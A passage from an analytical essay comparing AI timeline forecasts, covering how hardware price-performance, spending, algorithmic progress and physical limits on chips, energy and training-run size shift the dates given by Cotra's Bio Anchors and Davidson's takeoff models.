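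Barnett mainly objected that Cotra used fixed growth rates, and Hobbhahn agreed. Barnett expected later dates, but another reader pointed out that a wider range of hardware growth rates extends the forecast in both directions. By simple arithmetic, a hardware doubling time of 1.5 years moves the median earlier, to 2045, and a doubling time of 3.5 years moves it later by about the same amount.

The blogger Scott Alexander tried a 3.5-year doubling time in his 2022 essay *Biological Anchors*, and his median moved from 2052 to about 2065. But he also changed the weights on the anchors, cut maximum spending from 1% of GDP to 0.1%, lowered economic growth to 2%, and in some cases doubled Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress. Some of these changes delay the date and others bring it forward, so the 13-year shift doesn't measure the effect of the hardware change.

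### The superforecasters' inputs

The largest published shift comes from the comparison with a forecasting tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Hadshar and the institute wrote up the tournament's results together. The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on catastrophic risks. Either 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each question used in the comparison.

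The institute derived inputs for Cotra's model from the forecasters' predictions of related quantities. The forecasters predicted the lowest price of a given amount of processing speed on a widely used chip at the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050, and the institute calculated a doubling time from the median answers for 2024 and 2050. It did the same with predictions of spending on the largest AI experiment. For algorithms, it used predictions of how efficiently developers could train an image classifier, which covered only 2024 and 2030. The institute then put these figures into Cotra's spreadsheet and left everything else unchanged, including the training requirement.

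| | Cotra | Superforecasters' median | Superforecasters' range |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar at the start | 4 × 10^17 (2020 forecast), 3.8 × 10^18 (2022) | 7 × 10^17 | 3.6 × 10^17 to 1.5 × 10^18 |
| Doubling time of price-performance | 2.5 years | 4.1 years | 2.6 to 7.5 years |
| Cost of largest training run at the start | $1 billion | $35 million | $10 million to $70 million |
| Doubling time of spending | 2 or 2.5 years | 8.4 years | 6.7 to 11.2 years |
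| Doubling time of algorithmic efficiency | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years | 1.5 to 3.4 years |
| Chance that training is affordable by 2050 | 46% | 20% | 7% to 32% |
| Median arrival date | 2050 | about 2090 | about 2065 to after 2100 |

The last column combines all the fast figures at one end and all the slow ones at the other. Its hardware range is lopsided because, with Cotra's other inputs unchanged, a doubling time of 2.6 years delays the median by about six months, while one of 7.5 years delays it by 35 years (calculated here).

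The two hardware forecasts are partly about different things. The superforecasters predicted retail prices, while Cotra's 2022 figure included the discounts that large companies get. She also counted gains specific to machine learning, which the tournament question left out. Over the long run, Cotra and the superforecasters disagree mainly about whether something like optical computing will make computation much cheaper. The superforecasters gave several reasons for expecting slower progress, including physical limits, scarce materials and a war over Taiwan. Some had old data and unknowingly predicted future prices above those that buyers were already paying.

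Hadshar reports that spending is the largest cause of the later date. In 2050, price-performance is only about seven times higher in Cotra's 2020 forecast than in the superforecasters', but the cost of the largest training run is more than 1,000 times higher (arithmetic). Hers costs around $500 billion, while theirs works out to about $300 million.

Putting the superforecasters' figures into the model one factor at a time separates their effects:

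| Superforecasters' figures used for | Median (arithmetic) |
|---|---|
| Algorithms only | 2050 |
| Hardware only | 2061 |
| Spending only | 2071 |
| All three | 2088 |

Changing the hardware assumption adds about 9 years to Cotra's original forecast, or about 17 if the spending assumption has already been changed, because the same loss in price-performance takes longer to make up when budgets barely grow. Changing the spending assumption adds 19 or 28 years, depending on which assumption is changed first, so spending has the larger effect in both cases. Changing the rate of algorithmic progress makes little difference because even Cotra's slower rate reaches the limit of 3 orders of magnitude by the mid-2050s. This also explains why the institute found little change when it replaced the superforecasters' figure of 1.6 years with an adjusted figure of 2.7.

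The 2090 median therefore depends heavily on a spending forecast that actual spending soon exceeded. Hadshar noted that by 2023 a developer had spent more on a training run than the superforecasters expected by the end of 2024. Their price-performance forecast was also too low by then. Cotra's 2022 figure was closer but also wrong. Combining the superforecasters' hardware figures with Cotra's spending assumptions brings the median back to about 2061.

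The superforecasters themselves did not believe any of these dates. With their inputs, the model gives about a 35% chance that transformative AI is affordable by 2070. When asked directly how likely it was that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, the median superforecaster said 3.75%. They evidently doubted much more of the model than its three growth rates.

### Removing Moore's law

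Nostalgebraist went further than Barnett by comparing the model's results with and without Moore's law. The final case in his comparison has no Moore's law and relies on algorithmic progress. Of the published reruns, this one comes closest to isolating the effect of hardware progress.

Under the approximation used above, if price-performance stayed at its 2025 level while spending and algorithms followed Cotra's forecasts, the developer in 2100 could afford only as much effective compute as her original forecast gives it in 2042. Interpolating between Cotra's published probabilities then puts the chance of affording transformative AI by 2100 at roughly 30%, down from 78%. The same interpolation gives 22% by 2050 for the superforecasters' inputs, close to the 20% that the institute got from the full model.

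Nostalgebraist was right that the model, as Cotra built it, depends on Moore's law. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander replies that every forecast has background assumptions, such as no meteor hitting the Earth, and that the model is useful because it calculates a date once those are granted. That is fair as a defence of the method, but in 2020 continued hardware progress was a much less safe assumption than the absence of meteors. Cotra herself had seen the doubling time lengthen over the previous decade.

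Nostalgebraist had also warned in passing that the case without Moore's law depended on an algorithmic forecast based on a single paper about image classifiers, and this turned out to be the more important criticism.

### What the early 2020s showed

Alexander's 2026 review compares the growth that Cotra and Davidson expected with figures that John Crox took from Epoch AI. In this comparison, physical compute covers spending, price-performance and the length of the training run. Cotra and Davidson had left out the length of the training run.

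| Growth per year | Cotra and Davidson | Epoch AI figures |
|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | 2.8-fold (arithmetic) | 3.6-fold |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

When the shortfall is measured in orders of magnitude, algorithms account for 77% of it and physical compute for 23% (arithmetic). Longer training runs explain part of that 23%, so the error in price-performance must be a small share of the total. Crox's figures combine past data with projections of what companies plan to do, so the comparison is partly with another forecast.

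The 3.6-fold growth in the forecasters' column is faster than the roughly 2.4-fold growth that Cotra's inputs imply after 2025. It is closer to what she expected for the early 2020s, when the cost of the largest training run was to rise from at least $20 million at the end of 2020 to $1 billion in 2025. Her forecast for the decades after 2025 was therefore even further below the recent rate than the table suggests.

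Alexander concludes that Moore's law "didn't end up mattering very much", because the industry seems on track to build AGI before hardware progress breaks down. Recent history supports this. If price-performance had stayed at its 2020 level, developers would have missed about 0.84 orders of magnitude of improvement over six years, based on the trend of 0.14 a year. At 10.7-fold growth a year, that is about ten months of progress (arithmetic).

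His claim is harder to support for the years ahead, because it depends on how long algorithms keep improving. Tripling algorithmic efficiency every year from 2025, with the rest of Cotra's model unchanged, moves the median only from 2052 to 2050, because algorithms reach her limit of 3 OOM on algorithmic gains in about six years and then stop improving. Without that limit, the median moves to 2037. Alexander writes that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought the forecast very close to current expectations, but this is true only if the correction changes both the rate and the limit.

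Whether hardware matters depends on the same limit on algorithmic gains. If there is no limit, stopping all hardware progress in 2025 delays the 2037 median by only about two years. If the limit applies, the developer runs out of algorithmic gains by the early 2030s, and without cheaper chips the median again falls after 2200 (arithmetic). To reach the 2037 date, algorithms would have to improve by about 5.5 orders of magnitude after 2025, well beyond what Cotra allowed for most of her anchors. Hardware can be a minor factor only if gains of that size are available, or if the training requirement is much lower than she thought.

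A published reply to Alexander's review disputes that progress followed the path Cotra described at all. It argues that much of the recent speed-up came from test-time compute, the extra computation a model uses while working on an answer. It estimates that GPT-5 took at most about ten times as much computation to train as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation took about a hundred times as much as the one before. Alexander accepts that test-time compute changed the trend around 2024, but doubts that it affected Cotra's forecast much. One commenter partly agreed with him, arguing that long answers soon cost more than hiring a person to do the work, so training still determines the pace of progress.

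If the reply is right, Bio Anchors leaves out one way hardware prices affect the date. It estimates only when a developer can afford the training run. A system that needs a lot of computation for every answer also has to be cheap enough to run, and slower hardware progress would delay that too.

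## When does a hardware ceiling change the forecast?

A hardware ceiling delays the forecast only if hardware reaches it before the developer can afford the training requirement. Checking this takes one formula:

**years to reach the ceiling = doubling time × log2(ceiling / price-performance today)**

Bio Anchors sets a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP per dollar, 2.5 million times the 4 × 10^17 that Cotra forecast for 2025. Reaching it would take about 21 doublings, or until 2078 at her forecast rate. At her median date of 2052, price-performance would be about 7 × 10^20 FLOP per dollar, less than a thousandth of the ceiling. An ordinary logistic curve slows substantially only in the last few doublings before its ceiling.

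The ceiling matters more for Cotra's late dates. In 2100, it keeps price-performance more than 400 times below the uninterrupted trend. Algorithms would have to improve by 4.7 orders of magnitude for a developer spending 1% of GDP to afford the evolution anchor by then, compared with 2.0 without the ceiling (arithmetic). Only the most generous of Cotra's limits on algorithmic progress allow an improvement of 4.7 orders of magnitude.

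### How low the ceiling would have to be

Without a ceiling, FLOP per dollar would double ten times between 2025 and 2050, so a ceiling stops hardware progress by 2050 only if it is below about 4 × 10^20 FLOP per dollar. Cotra's ceiling is 2,500 times higher. The table uses the same approximation as before, with her other 2020 inputs unchanged.

| Ceiling, FLOP per dollar | Year hardware reaches it | Median (arithmetic) |
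|---|---|---|
| 10^24 (Cotra) | 2078 | 2052 |
| 4 × 10^20 | 2050 | 2054 |
| 2 × 10^20 | 2047 | 2072 |
| 10^20 | 2045 | 2096 |

A ceiling above about 7 × 10^20 has no effect on the median, but a ceiling slightly below that starts to delay it by decades. Once spending and algorithms have also reached their limits, only economic growth can make up for a lower ceiling, and at 3% a year it takes more than 23 years to offset a halving. If algorithms could keep improving at Cotra's rate, a ceiling of 10^20 would move the median to about 2060 instead of 2096.

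Cotra's 2022 correction to her starting price makes the ceiling slightly more relevant. With the correction, price-performance reaches 10^24 FLOP per dollar in 2070. At the corrected median date of 2048 it is about 2 × 10^21, so any ceiling below that level would delay the forecast.

Estimates of physical limits are rarely in FLOP per dollar. Some estimates concern the FLOP per second that one chip can reach. To convert this to FLOP per dollar, a forecaster also needs to know what the chip costs and how long it stays in use, and both can change after chip performance stops improving. Other estimates concern the size of a training run. Past a certain size, adding chips no longer makes a run finish sooner, however cheap the chips are.

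### A forecast of where chip performance stops

Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*, by Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu, is the most detailed forecast of a performance ceiling. It uses data on 1,948 graphics chips (GPUs) released between 2006 and 2021. It measures performance in FP32, the 32-bit number format, and leaves out the specialised circuits that AI training relies on.

They first looked for features that explain a chip's performance. From 21 candidates they kept two, the number of cores (the units that compute in parallel) and the size of the transistors. Their fitted equation is roughly:

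**log10(FLOP per second) = 10.07 + 0.92 × log10(cores) − 0.40 × log10(transistor size in nanometres)**

Together, the two features explain 95% of the variation in performance, and the number of cores alone explains almost 94%. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu then extended the trend in each feature. Across all the GPUs in their data, the number of cores doubled every 2.7 years and transistor size halved every 4.8 years. If we put these rates into the equation, extra cores account for about 80% of the growth in performance. But makers could add so many cores mainly because transistors were shrinking, so the limits on the two features aren't independent.

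Hobbhahn and Besiroglu's model next limits how far transistors can shrink. A silicon atom is about half a nanometre across, and researchers have built a prototype transistor with a part 0.7 nanometres wide. The model treats 0.7 nanometres as a hard boundary and puts most of its probability on a limit below 3 nanometres. Once transistors stop shrinking, designers can still fit more cores on a chip by using fewer transistors for each. The lowest figure in the data was 600,000 transistors per core, and chips used for large AI experiments had at least four times as many. The model therefore lets the number of transistors per core fall only to somewhere around one or two million.

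Hobbhahn and Besiroglu ran the projection 1,000 times with different limits and trend lines for the best chips. The median run reaches the limit on transistor size in 2030 and the limit on cores in 2033. Performance levels off between 2027 and 2035, at 10^14 to 10^15 FLOP per second.

Chips have already reached the bottom of that range. Nvidia rates its RTX 5090, a gaming card from January 2025, at about 1.05 × 10^14 FLOP per second in FP32, and its B200 data-centre chip at roughly 0.8 × 10^14. If performance doubles every 2.7 years, the rate the model uses for top chips, another tenfold increase would take about nine years. These figures fit the forecast so far, but they can't confirm a plateau that lies mostly in the future.

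However, FP32 performance is the wrong measure for AI training. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, already performs about 10^15 FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers, which is the top of the predicted range. The model leaves out the smaller number formats and dedicated circuits that make this speed possible.

The plateau's height also depends on the choice of trend line, even when the physical limits are the same. When Hobbhahn and Besiroglu repeated the exercise for the typical GPU instead of the best ones, projected performance levelled off later, around 2039, and several times higher, between 3 × 10^14 and 5 × 10^15. The typical chip can't end up faster than the best one, and they regard the second result as an overestimate.

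The paper lists other weaknesses. Transistor shrinking could slow before it reaches any physical limit, since research budgets can't grow exponentially forever. The model doesn't treat heat separately, and it assumes that AI workloads can use far more cores at once. It also leaves out three-dimensional chips and every technology other than the present kind of transistor.

They give the limit as 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP per dollar, assuming a chip is used for three years. This looks like FLOP per chip, because a chip running at 10^14 FLOP per second for three years performs about 10^22 FLOP. Dividing by $5,000, the price of a top GPU in Epoch AI's later work, gives 2 × 10^18 to 2 × 10^19 FLOP per dollar. Cotra's corrected figure for 2025 is already in that range because it counts 16-bit operations. Using the FP32 plateau directly as a ceiling in her model would therefore wrongly stop hardware progress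 almost at once.

### How the Direct Approach uses that forecast

In the Direct Approach model, Epoch AI starts from the FP32 projection and adds two adjustments that make it usable for AI.

The first is specialisation, which covers smaller number formats, better use of memory and circuits designed for AI. The typical run adds 0.1 OOM a year from specialisation until the total gain reaches a factor of 250. Epoch AI based this cap partly on Google's TPU, an AI chip whose first version was 15 to 30 times faster than GPUs of its time. Later versions added about another factor of ten. At the typical rate, specialisation takes 24 years to reach the cap, so it can continue into the mid-2040s, well after transistors stop shrinking.

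The published specification writes this cap with "max", which presumably should be "min". Using "max" would give every chip at least the full 250-fold gain from the first year. That conflicts with the accompanying text and with the model's starting figure of 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar in 2023, which matches a chip with little or no such gain.

The second adjustment is to the chip's working life. If performance grows by a fraction r each year, the model sets the life as follows:

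**years in use = 1.2 / (r + 0.1)**

At 30% growth, a buyer replaces the chip after three years. If progress stops, the chip stays in use for 12 years and does four times as much work for the same purchase price. This is a one-time gain of 0.6 orders of magnitude in price-performance, though it ignores the electricity that an old chip uses. (The specification also errs here by using the ratio of one year's performance to the previous year's without subtracting 1. The calculation above follows Epoch AI's explanation and worked example.)

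Together, the adjustments turn the FP32 plateau into a price ceiling of about 2 × 10^21 to 2 × 10^22 FLOP per dollar (calculated here), which is 50 to 500 times below Cotra's ceiling. On her 2020 path, hardware would reach this lower ceiling between 2056 and 2064, too late to change the 2052 median. With her 2022 starting price, the bottom of the range is just low enough to change the forecast.

The Direct Approach gives a 57% chance of TAI by 2030, 85% by 2050 and 91% by 2100. Its median is 2029, its 10th percentile 2025 and its 90th percentile 2084. The median comes before the typical run reaches either limit in the GPU forecast, so the ceiling can hardly affect it. Limits matter in the 55 years between the median and the 90th percentile, but hardware isn't the only factor that has a limit. With typical values for each input, effective compute can grow by about 13 orders of magnitude from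 its starting level before economic growth is the only thing still increasing it. Algorithms supply about 5 of these, hardware 4 and spending 3 to 4 (arithmetic). A hardware ceiling ten times lower would remove one of the 13.

*XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* also suggests that hardware matters less than other inputs. When tournament forecasters' answers replace Epoch AI's inputs, most of the change in the results comes from slower growth in spending and algorithmic efficiency.

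### A ceiling set by electricity

Even if chips were free, a developer would still have to pay for the power to run them. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates how far this cost can fall for CMOS, the technology behind nearly all of today's digital chips.

The energy estimate for an operation has two parts. The first is the energy used to switch transistors, which is the energy per switch multiplied by the number of switches. Erasing a bit always releases some heat, which sets a physical minimum for the energy per switch, and a reliable transistor needs 10 to 100 times that minimum. The second is the energy used to charge the wires that carry signals. It depends on the number and length of the wires, their capacitance per unit of length, and the square of the voltage. Wires already seem to account for most of a chip's energy use,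 because their electrical properties improve little as transistors shrink.

Several of these quantities are very uncertain. Ho and colleagues allow between 30 and 3,000 transistor switches per 4-bit operation, and between 0.1 and 0.6 volts. Sampling across all the ranges gave a central estimate of 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule. A 16-bit operation takes about 16 times as much energy, so the limit is 2.9 × 10^14 16-bit operations per joule. That is 207 times the efficiency of an H100, and one standard deviation multiplies or divides the limit by about five. Energy efficiency has been doubling about every 2.7 years. If that continued, it would take about 21 years to go from the H100's efficiency to the central estimate of the limit.

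At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the price Ho and colleagues use, a dollar buys 3.6 × 10^7 joules, which puts the limit at about 10^22 FLOP per dollar of electricity. Cotra's ceiling of 10^24 is a hundred times higher, so it can't be right for 16-bit training unless electricity becomes much cheaper or another technology replaces CMOS.

Her median could still be right. The 2052 date needs about 7 × 10^20 FLOP per dollar and the corrected 2048 date about 2 × 10^21, both below the electricity limit. The margin for the 2048 date is small, though. If a training run gets half of its chips' theoretical performance while drawing full power, and the efficiency limit is one standard deviation below the central estimate, the electricity limit drops to about 10^21, which would delay that date.

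Electricity matters much less at present. Ho and colleagues put the price of an H100 at about $30,000 in 2023 and the cost of the electricity it uses over five years at about $3,000. As long as the chip accounts for most of the cost, makers can keep raising FLOP per dollar by cutting its price, even if energy efficiency stops improving.

### A ceiling on a single training run

A developer could have enough money for a training run and still be unable to finish it in a reasonable time. The chips have to exchange results as they work, and the more chips a developer adds, the less arithmetic each one does between exchanges. *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) models this for three-month runs on H100 chips with 2024 training methods. In this model, chips start to spend much of their time waiting once a run exceeds about 2 × 10^28 FLOP. At about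 2 × 10^31 FLOP, a run becomes impossible however many chips the developer buys.

Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* derives the second limit, the latency wall, in a few steps. A model with N parameters trains on about 20N tokens (pieces of text). It processes them in batches of B tokens and updates its parameters after each batch, which makes 20N/B updates. The updates have to happen one after another. Within each one, data passes forwards and backwards through every layer, with two matrix multiplications per layer each way, and each multiplication takes at least some minimum time. The whole run can't be shorter than the sum of these minimum times, which gives:

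**largest N = (run length × B) / (80 × layers × minimum time)**

The largest model has about 400 trillion parameters and takes about 2 × 10^31 FLOP to train, assuming 120 layers, batches of 4 million tokens, a minimum time of 9 microseconds and a three-month run.

Unlike the price ceilings, this ceiling is reached before the median date in Bio Anchors. On Cotra's 2020 path, the largest affordable run passes 2 × 10^28 FLOP of physical computation in about 2031 and 2 × 10^31 in about 2042. The 2052 median requires 4 × 10^32 FLOP, about 19 times more than the 2 × 10^31 limit.

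Longer training runs can raise this limit. A run that lasts twice as long can train twice as many parameters on twice as many tokens, so the limit rises fourfold. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph derive the same rule, that the limit grows with the square of the run's length. Raising it 19-fold would take a run of about 13 months. In the discussion of *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, a commenter from Epoch AI says that runs have been getting about 30% longer each year, which would naively mean nine-month runs by the end of the decade. Developers now avoid runs of more than about six months because their chips and methods would be out of date by the end. That concern would weaken if hardware stopped improving.

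Making a run longer isn't enough, because a run close to the wall wastes most of its chips' capacity and so costs far more per useful FLOP. Better connections between chips would help. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph find that cutting all delays tenfold would raise the run size at which efficiency falls, from 2 × 10^28 FLOP to 10^29. Connecting every chip at the speed now available only within a small group would raise it to 4 × 10^29, and doing both would raise it to 5 × 10^31. By the square rule, a run of eight or nine months would then reach the size that the 2052 median needs. They say this combination may be unrealistically optimistic. Delays have improved more slowly than any other relevant measure of hardware since 2017.

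Larger batches may be the more promising route, since they mean fewer updates. Epoch AI cites one study of how batch size can grow with training data, and that growth would move the efficiency limit to 3 × 10^30 FLOP. A more aggressive rule moves it to 3 × 10^33, though Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider that rather optimistic. They also stress that their estimates could be off by one or two orders of magnitude, because small errors in the inputs have large effects. The latency wall therefore doesn't prove that Bio Anchors dates are too early, but those dates do depend on better connections or training methods as well as cheaper chips, and the model leaves out that dependence.

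The loss of efficiency in very large runs changes short forecasts only slightly. In the recent-rates example, a developer starts from a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP and ends with one of about 1.4 × 10^29, seven times the size at which efficiency starts to fall. Beyond that size, ten times as many chips do about five times as much work. The lost efficiency adds three to five months to the 4.9-year wait (arithmetic).

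A faster chip can lower this ceiling. The efficiency limit is 3 × 10^28 FLOP for Nvidia's older A100 but 2 × 10^28 for the H100, because the H100's arithmetic improved more than its connections did. A forecaster who looks only at FLOP per dollar would count the H100 as an improvement and miss the lower limit.

### Could new technology move the ceilings?

These limits apply to particular technologies, and several known alternatives are not subject to them. An analysis by the blogger Veedrac, which Hobbhahn and Besiroglu cite, estimates that chipmakers could still pack transistors 20 to 100 times more densely, though the upper end depends on whether they can stack circuits in layers. Designers could also use fewer transistors for each operation. Ho and colleagues calculate that an H100 has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it performs per clock cycle, while a bare 16-bit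 multiplier needs around 5,000. Many of the extra transistors support other functions, so a more specialised chip could omit some of them.

Packing transistors more tightly does less to ease the electricity limit. Stacking shortens some wires but makes heat harder to remove. Larger gains would probably need a different kind of device. Ho and colleagues exclude reversible circuits, which recover the energy of each switch instead of losing it as heat, along with analog chips, optical connections and designs that compute inside the memory.

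Hobbhahn and Besiroglu doubt that any of these alternatives will be ready just when the current approach reaches its limits. The industry has spent decades and enormous sums on making today's transistors, so even a better technology would need a lot of time and money to catch up. Some alternatives also depend on small components and would run into the same size limits. They also say that their expertise on alternatives is limited.

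If hardware progress stalled early, the date of the next technology could matter more than the height of the ceiling. In the case above, price-performance stops at 10^20 FLOP per dollar in 2045 and the median moves to 2096. If a new kind of chip arrived in 2065 and price-performance resumed doubling every 2.5 years, the developer could afford the training run by about 2068 (arithmetic).

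## How do economic takeoff models respond to hardware assumptions?

Davidson's Full Takeoff Model treats hardware progress as a result of chip research instead of a fixed input, but its AGI dates depend more on other inputs. By our arithmetic, varying the returns to chip research across their historical range changes the arrival of AGI by about one to two years. In John Crox's 2025 rerun of the model, lowering only the training requirement changed the arrival date by eight years.

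### How research spending makes computation cheaper

Davidson assumes that chip research keeps paying off but gets steadily harder. His full *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) uses a semi-endogenous growth model, a standard economic model of research with diminishing returns. Let S be all the money ever spent on semiconductor research, adjusted for inflation. Each time S doubles, FLOP per dollar doubles r times:

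**FLOP per dollar = constant × S^r**

**growth of FLOP per dollar = r × growth of S**

The returns parameter, r, is the main hardware input. Returns diminish even when r is 5, since each doubling of FLOP per dollar takes about 15% more research than the one before. Davidson estimated r by dividing the growth of FLOP per dollar by the growth of S over several periods. His growth rates are continuous, so the doubling time is 0.69 divided by the rate.

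| Period | Growth of S per year | Growth of FLOP per dollar per year | Doubling time (arithmetic) | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–2008 | 8.5% | 61% | 1.1 years | 7.1 |
| 2008–2018 | 5.4% | 23% | 3.0 years | 4.3 |
| 2006–2022, GPUs only | 5.4% | 28% | 2.5 years | 5.2 |

The model's median value for r is 5.2, the GPU figure. The model then lowers r towards zero as FLOP per dollar approaches physical limits, so progress slows gradually instead of stopping on a given date. It also allows for researchers duplicating each other's work, so doubling a year's spending less than doubles that year's progress.

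Inflation-adjusted spending on chip research has recently grown by 4% or 5% a year. Davidson expects it to grow by 17% a year after "wake up", his term for when governments and companies recognise how much AI could be worth. The model assumes wake up happens when AI can readily automate 6% of tasks. He bases the 17% on loosely comparable cases, such as American defence research between 1950 and 1962 (15% a year) and Nvidia's research budget between 2016 and 2021 (19%). Growth below 8% or above 35% would surprise him.

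Multiplying 17% by 5.2 gives 88% a year, or a doubling about every nine months. But the model doesn't reach that rate for well over a decade, because the formula uses the growth of the accumulated total, S. Decades of past research make S large compared with any one year's spending, so faster growth in the yearly budget takes a long time to show up. If S was growing by 4.5% a year before wake-up, the doubling times work out as follows:

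| Years after wake-up (arithmetic) | r = 4.3 | r = 5.2 | r = 7.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.6 years | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |
| 5 | 2.1 years | 1.7 years | 1.3 years |
| 10 | 1.4 years | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |

A sudden jump in spending has no such lag. If the industry doubled its research budget overnight, S would immediately grow twice as fast. Davidson leaves such jumps out of the model and worries that this makes it too conservative.

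He also caps spending on chip research, at 3% of world output in the full report and 1% of GDP in the summary for Open Philanthropy. The difference hardly affects when AGI arrives, because spending that grows 17% a year would take about 15 years to reach even the lower cap (our calculation), and the model usually reaches AGI sooner than that after wake-up.

### How AI labour speeds up chip research

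AI systems enter the same equation by adding to yearly research. According to the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the model has three production functions, one each for hardware research, software research and the rest of the economy. Each combines people, capital and effective compute. In the simplest version of Davidson's automation model, with f as the fraction of research tasks that AI performs, this becomes:

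**yearly research = people^(1 − f) × effective compute^f**

When f, the share of research tasks AI performs, is zero, research depends only on people. As f rises, research depends more on effective compute, which grows much faster than the number of researchers. For example, if human input grows by 17% a year and the effective compute available for research grows by 76% (the sum of Davidson's central rates for chip supply, hardware and software), an AI that performs a quarter of the tasks contributes 19 percentage points of the growth in yearly research (0.25 × 76), and people contribute about 13 (0.75 × 17). Davidson likewise estimates that AI's effect on hardware becomes significant relative to that of rising human investment when AI has automated about 25% of tasks.

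This creates a loop in which cheaper computation lets developers train more capable AI and run more copies of it, the AI does more chip research, and computation gets cheaper still. Davidson's slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, list the model's median doubling times for FLOP per dollar. Ten years before full automation, the doubling time is 3.1 years, and five years before, it is still 2.7. It then drops to 1.2 years with two years to go and 0.3 with one year to go. For most of the forecast, the Full Takeoff Model's hardware path therefore looks much like the kind of trend that Bio Anchors takes as an input.

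Capital requirements and manufacturing delays limit the loop. Neither people nor AI can do the work of laboratories and machines, so the model assigns a fixed share of research tasks to capital. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AGIs with no extra capital would speed up hardware research about 100-fold. The model also allows about a year for new designs to reach developers, because manufacturers may have to upgrade or build factories first.

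### How much each input matters

A simplified version of the model shows the relative size of these effects during takeoff, which Davidson measures from AI that can readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can automate all of them. His best guess is that this takes a 4 OOM increase in effective compute. One OOM comes from giving the largest training run a bigger share of the world's chips. The rest comes from annual growth of 22% in chip supply and 31% in software, plus hardware progress as calculated above. This version leaves out AI labour and gives a takeoff of 7.7 years, close to the 8 years in Davidson's own simple version.

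| Input changed (all durations are arithmetic) | Slow case | Takeoff | Fast case | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in effective compute | 8 OOM | 15.6 years | 2 OOM | 2.9 years |
| Returns to software research (central value 1.25) | 0.8 | 8.6 years | 5 | 3.9 years |
| Growth of chip research budgets (17%) | 8% | 8.7 years | 35% | 6.2 years |
| Returns to chip research (5.2) | 4.3 | 8.2 years | 7.1 | 6.9 years |
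| Delay before new chips arrive (none) | 1 year | 8.0 years | – | – |

The software range is the one Davidson samples from, and the hardware range covers his estimates for different historical periods. Software returns matter more here in large part because they are much less certain. Hardware progress as a whole is still important, since crossing the gap would take 13 years if it stopped at the start of takeoff.

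The lag in accumulated research matters more than the exact value of r. If S grew by 17% from the first day, takeoff would last 4.9 years instead of 7.7. If chip companies doubled their research budgets at wake-up and then raised them by 17% a year, takeoff would last 6.2 years.

According to Davidson's summary, the complete model includes bottlenecks that his simple version ignores, which lengthen takeoff to about 12 years in his best-guess scenario. AI labour then shortens it to about 5 years. Sampling all the uncertain inputs brings the median down to about 3 years.

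Davidson reports that doubling software returns from 1.25 to 2.5 brings AGI forward by about three years. In Crox's rerun, lowering the training requirement by 3.7 orders of magnitude, from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP, brought full automation forward by eight years.

Lower hardware returns (r) delay the start of takeoff, and higher returns bring it forward. The largest training run had used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP when Davidson wrote, and his best guess is that AI able to perform 20% of tasks would require 10^32. The median run in the model's Monte Carlo analysis reaches 20% automation in 2038, so effective compute has to grow by about 0.46 orders of magnitude a year from 2022. Takeoff would start about 8 months later with r at 4.3 instead of 5.2, and about 14 months earlier with r at 7.1. After adding the changes in the length of takeoff, the calculated arrival date is just over a year later or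 about two years earlier. The true range is probably somewhat narrower, since AI labour shortens takeoff.

These shifts are small compared with the overall uncertainty. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* reports a Monte Carlo analysis of 10,000 sampled sets of inputs, in which the median date for AGI is 2043, the 10th percentile is 2029 and the 80th is 2070. The median also differs between versions, with the mathematical description giving 2045 and a takeoff of 3.6 years instead of 2.9.

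### Why the arrival date and the length of takeoff can move differently

Slower hardware progress before AI can automate 20% of tasks delays AGI without necessarily lengthening takeoff, because takeoff is measured from that point. Assumptions about chip research after wake-up can't change the date of wake-up, so they affect when AGI arrives only by lengthening or shortening the few years between wake-up and AGI.

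Early hardware progress can also affect takeoff indirectly, by changing how many chips developers have left to use. Davidson thought that if takeoff started before 2030, developers could still increase the largest run's share of the world's chips by 1 to 3 OOM, compared with 1 to 2 OOM if it started after 2030. In the simplified calculation, increasing that share by one more OOM shortens takeoff from 7.7 years to 5.4 (arithmetic). Cheaper chips in the 2020s could therefore bring AGI closer both by starting takeoff earlier and by making it faster.

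Some inputs that shorten takeoff also delay AGI. If AGI needs 10^36 FLOP and the gap between automating 20% of tasks and AGI is only 1 OOM, AI can't reach 20% until someone trains it with 10^35 FLOP. Takeoff is then short, but AGI arrives later than it would with a wider gap, because AI gives researchers little help on the way. Calling an input "aggressive" is therefore ambiguous, since it can mean a fast takeoff or an early AGI date.

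Adoption delays matter mostly late in a takeoff, when hardware improves fastest. When FLOP per dollar doubles every 2.7 years, waiting another year for new chips reduces a developer's FLOP per dollar by a factor of 1.3. At a doubling time of 0.3 years, the reduction would work out to a factor of ten, unless chipmakers found a way to shorten the wait.

The hardware ceiling also has its effect late. In Crox's central scenario, hardware improves by about 4 orders of magnitude in the two years around full automation. Starting from Cotra's corrected price for 2025 and her 2.5-year doubling time, hardware would reach nearly 10^23 FLOP per dollar by the end of the decade (our calculation). Ho and colleagues' estimate of how efficient today's chip technology can become allows only about 10^22 FLOP per dollar of electricity. Most of the surge would therefore need a new technology, and without one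 it would stop early. Either way, the date of full automation would change little, because most of the surge comes at or after that date, but the pace of AI progress afterwards could change a great deal.

### Crox's 2025 rerun

Crox updated the model with Epoch AI's data on growth in computation and algorithms, and with a new estimate of how much work AI could already do. He ran each update separately and then combined them.

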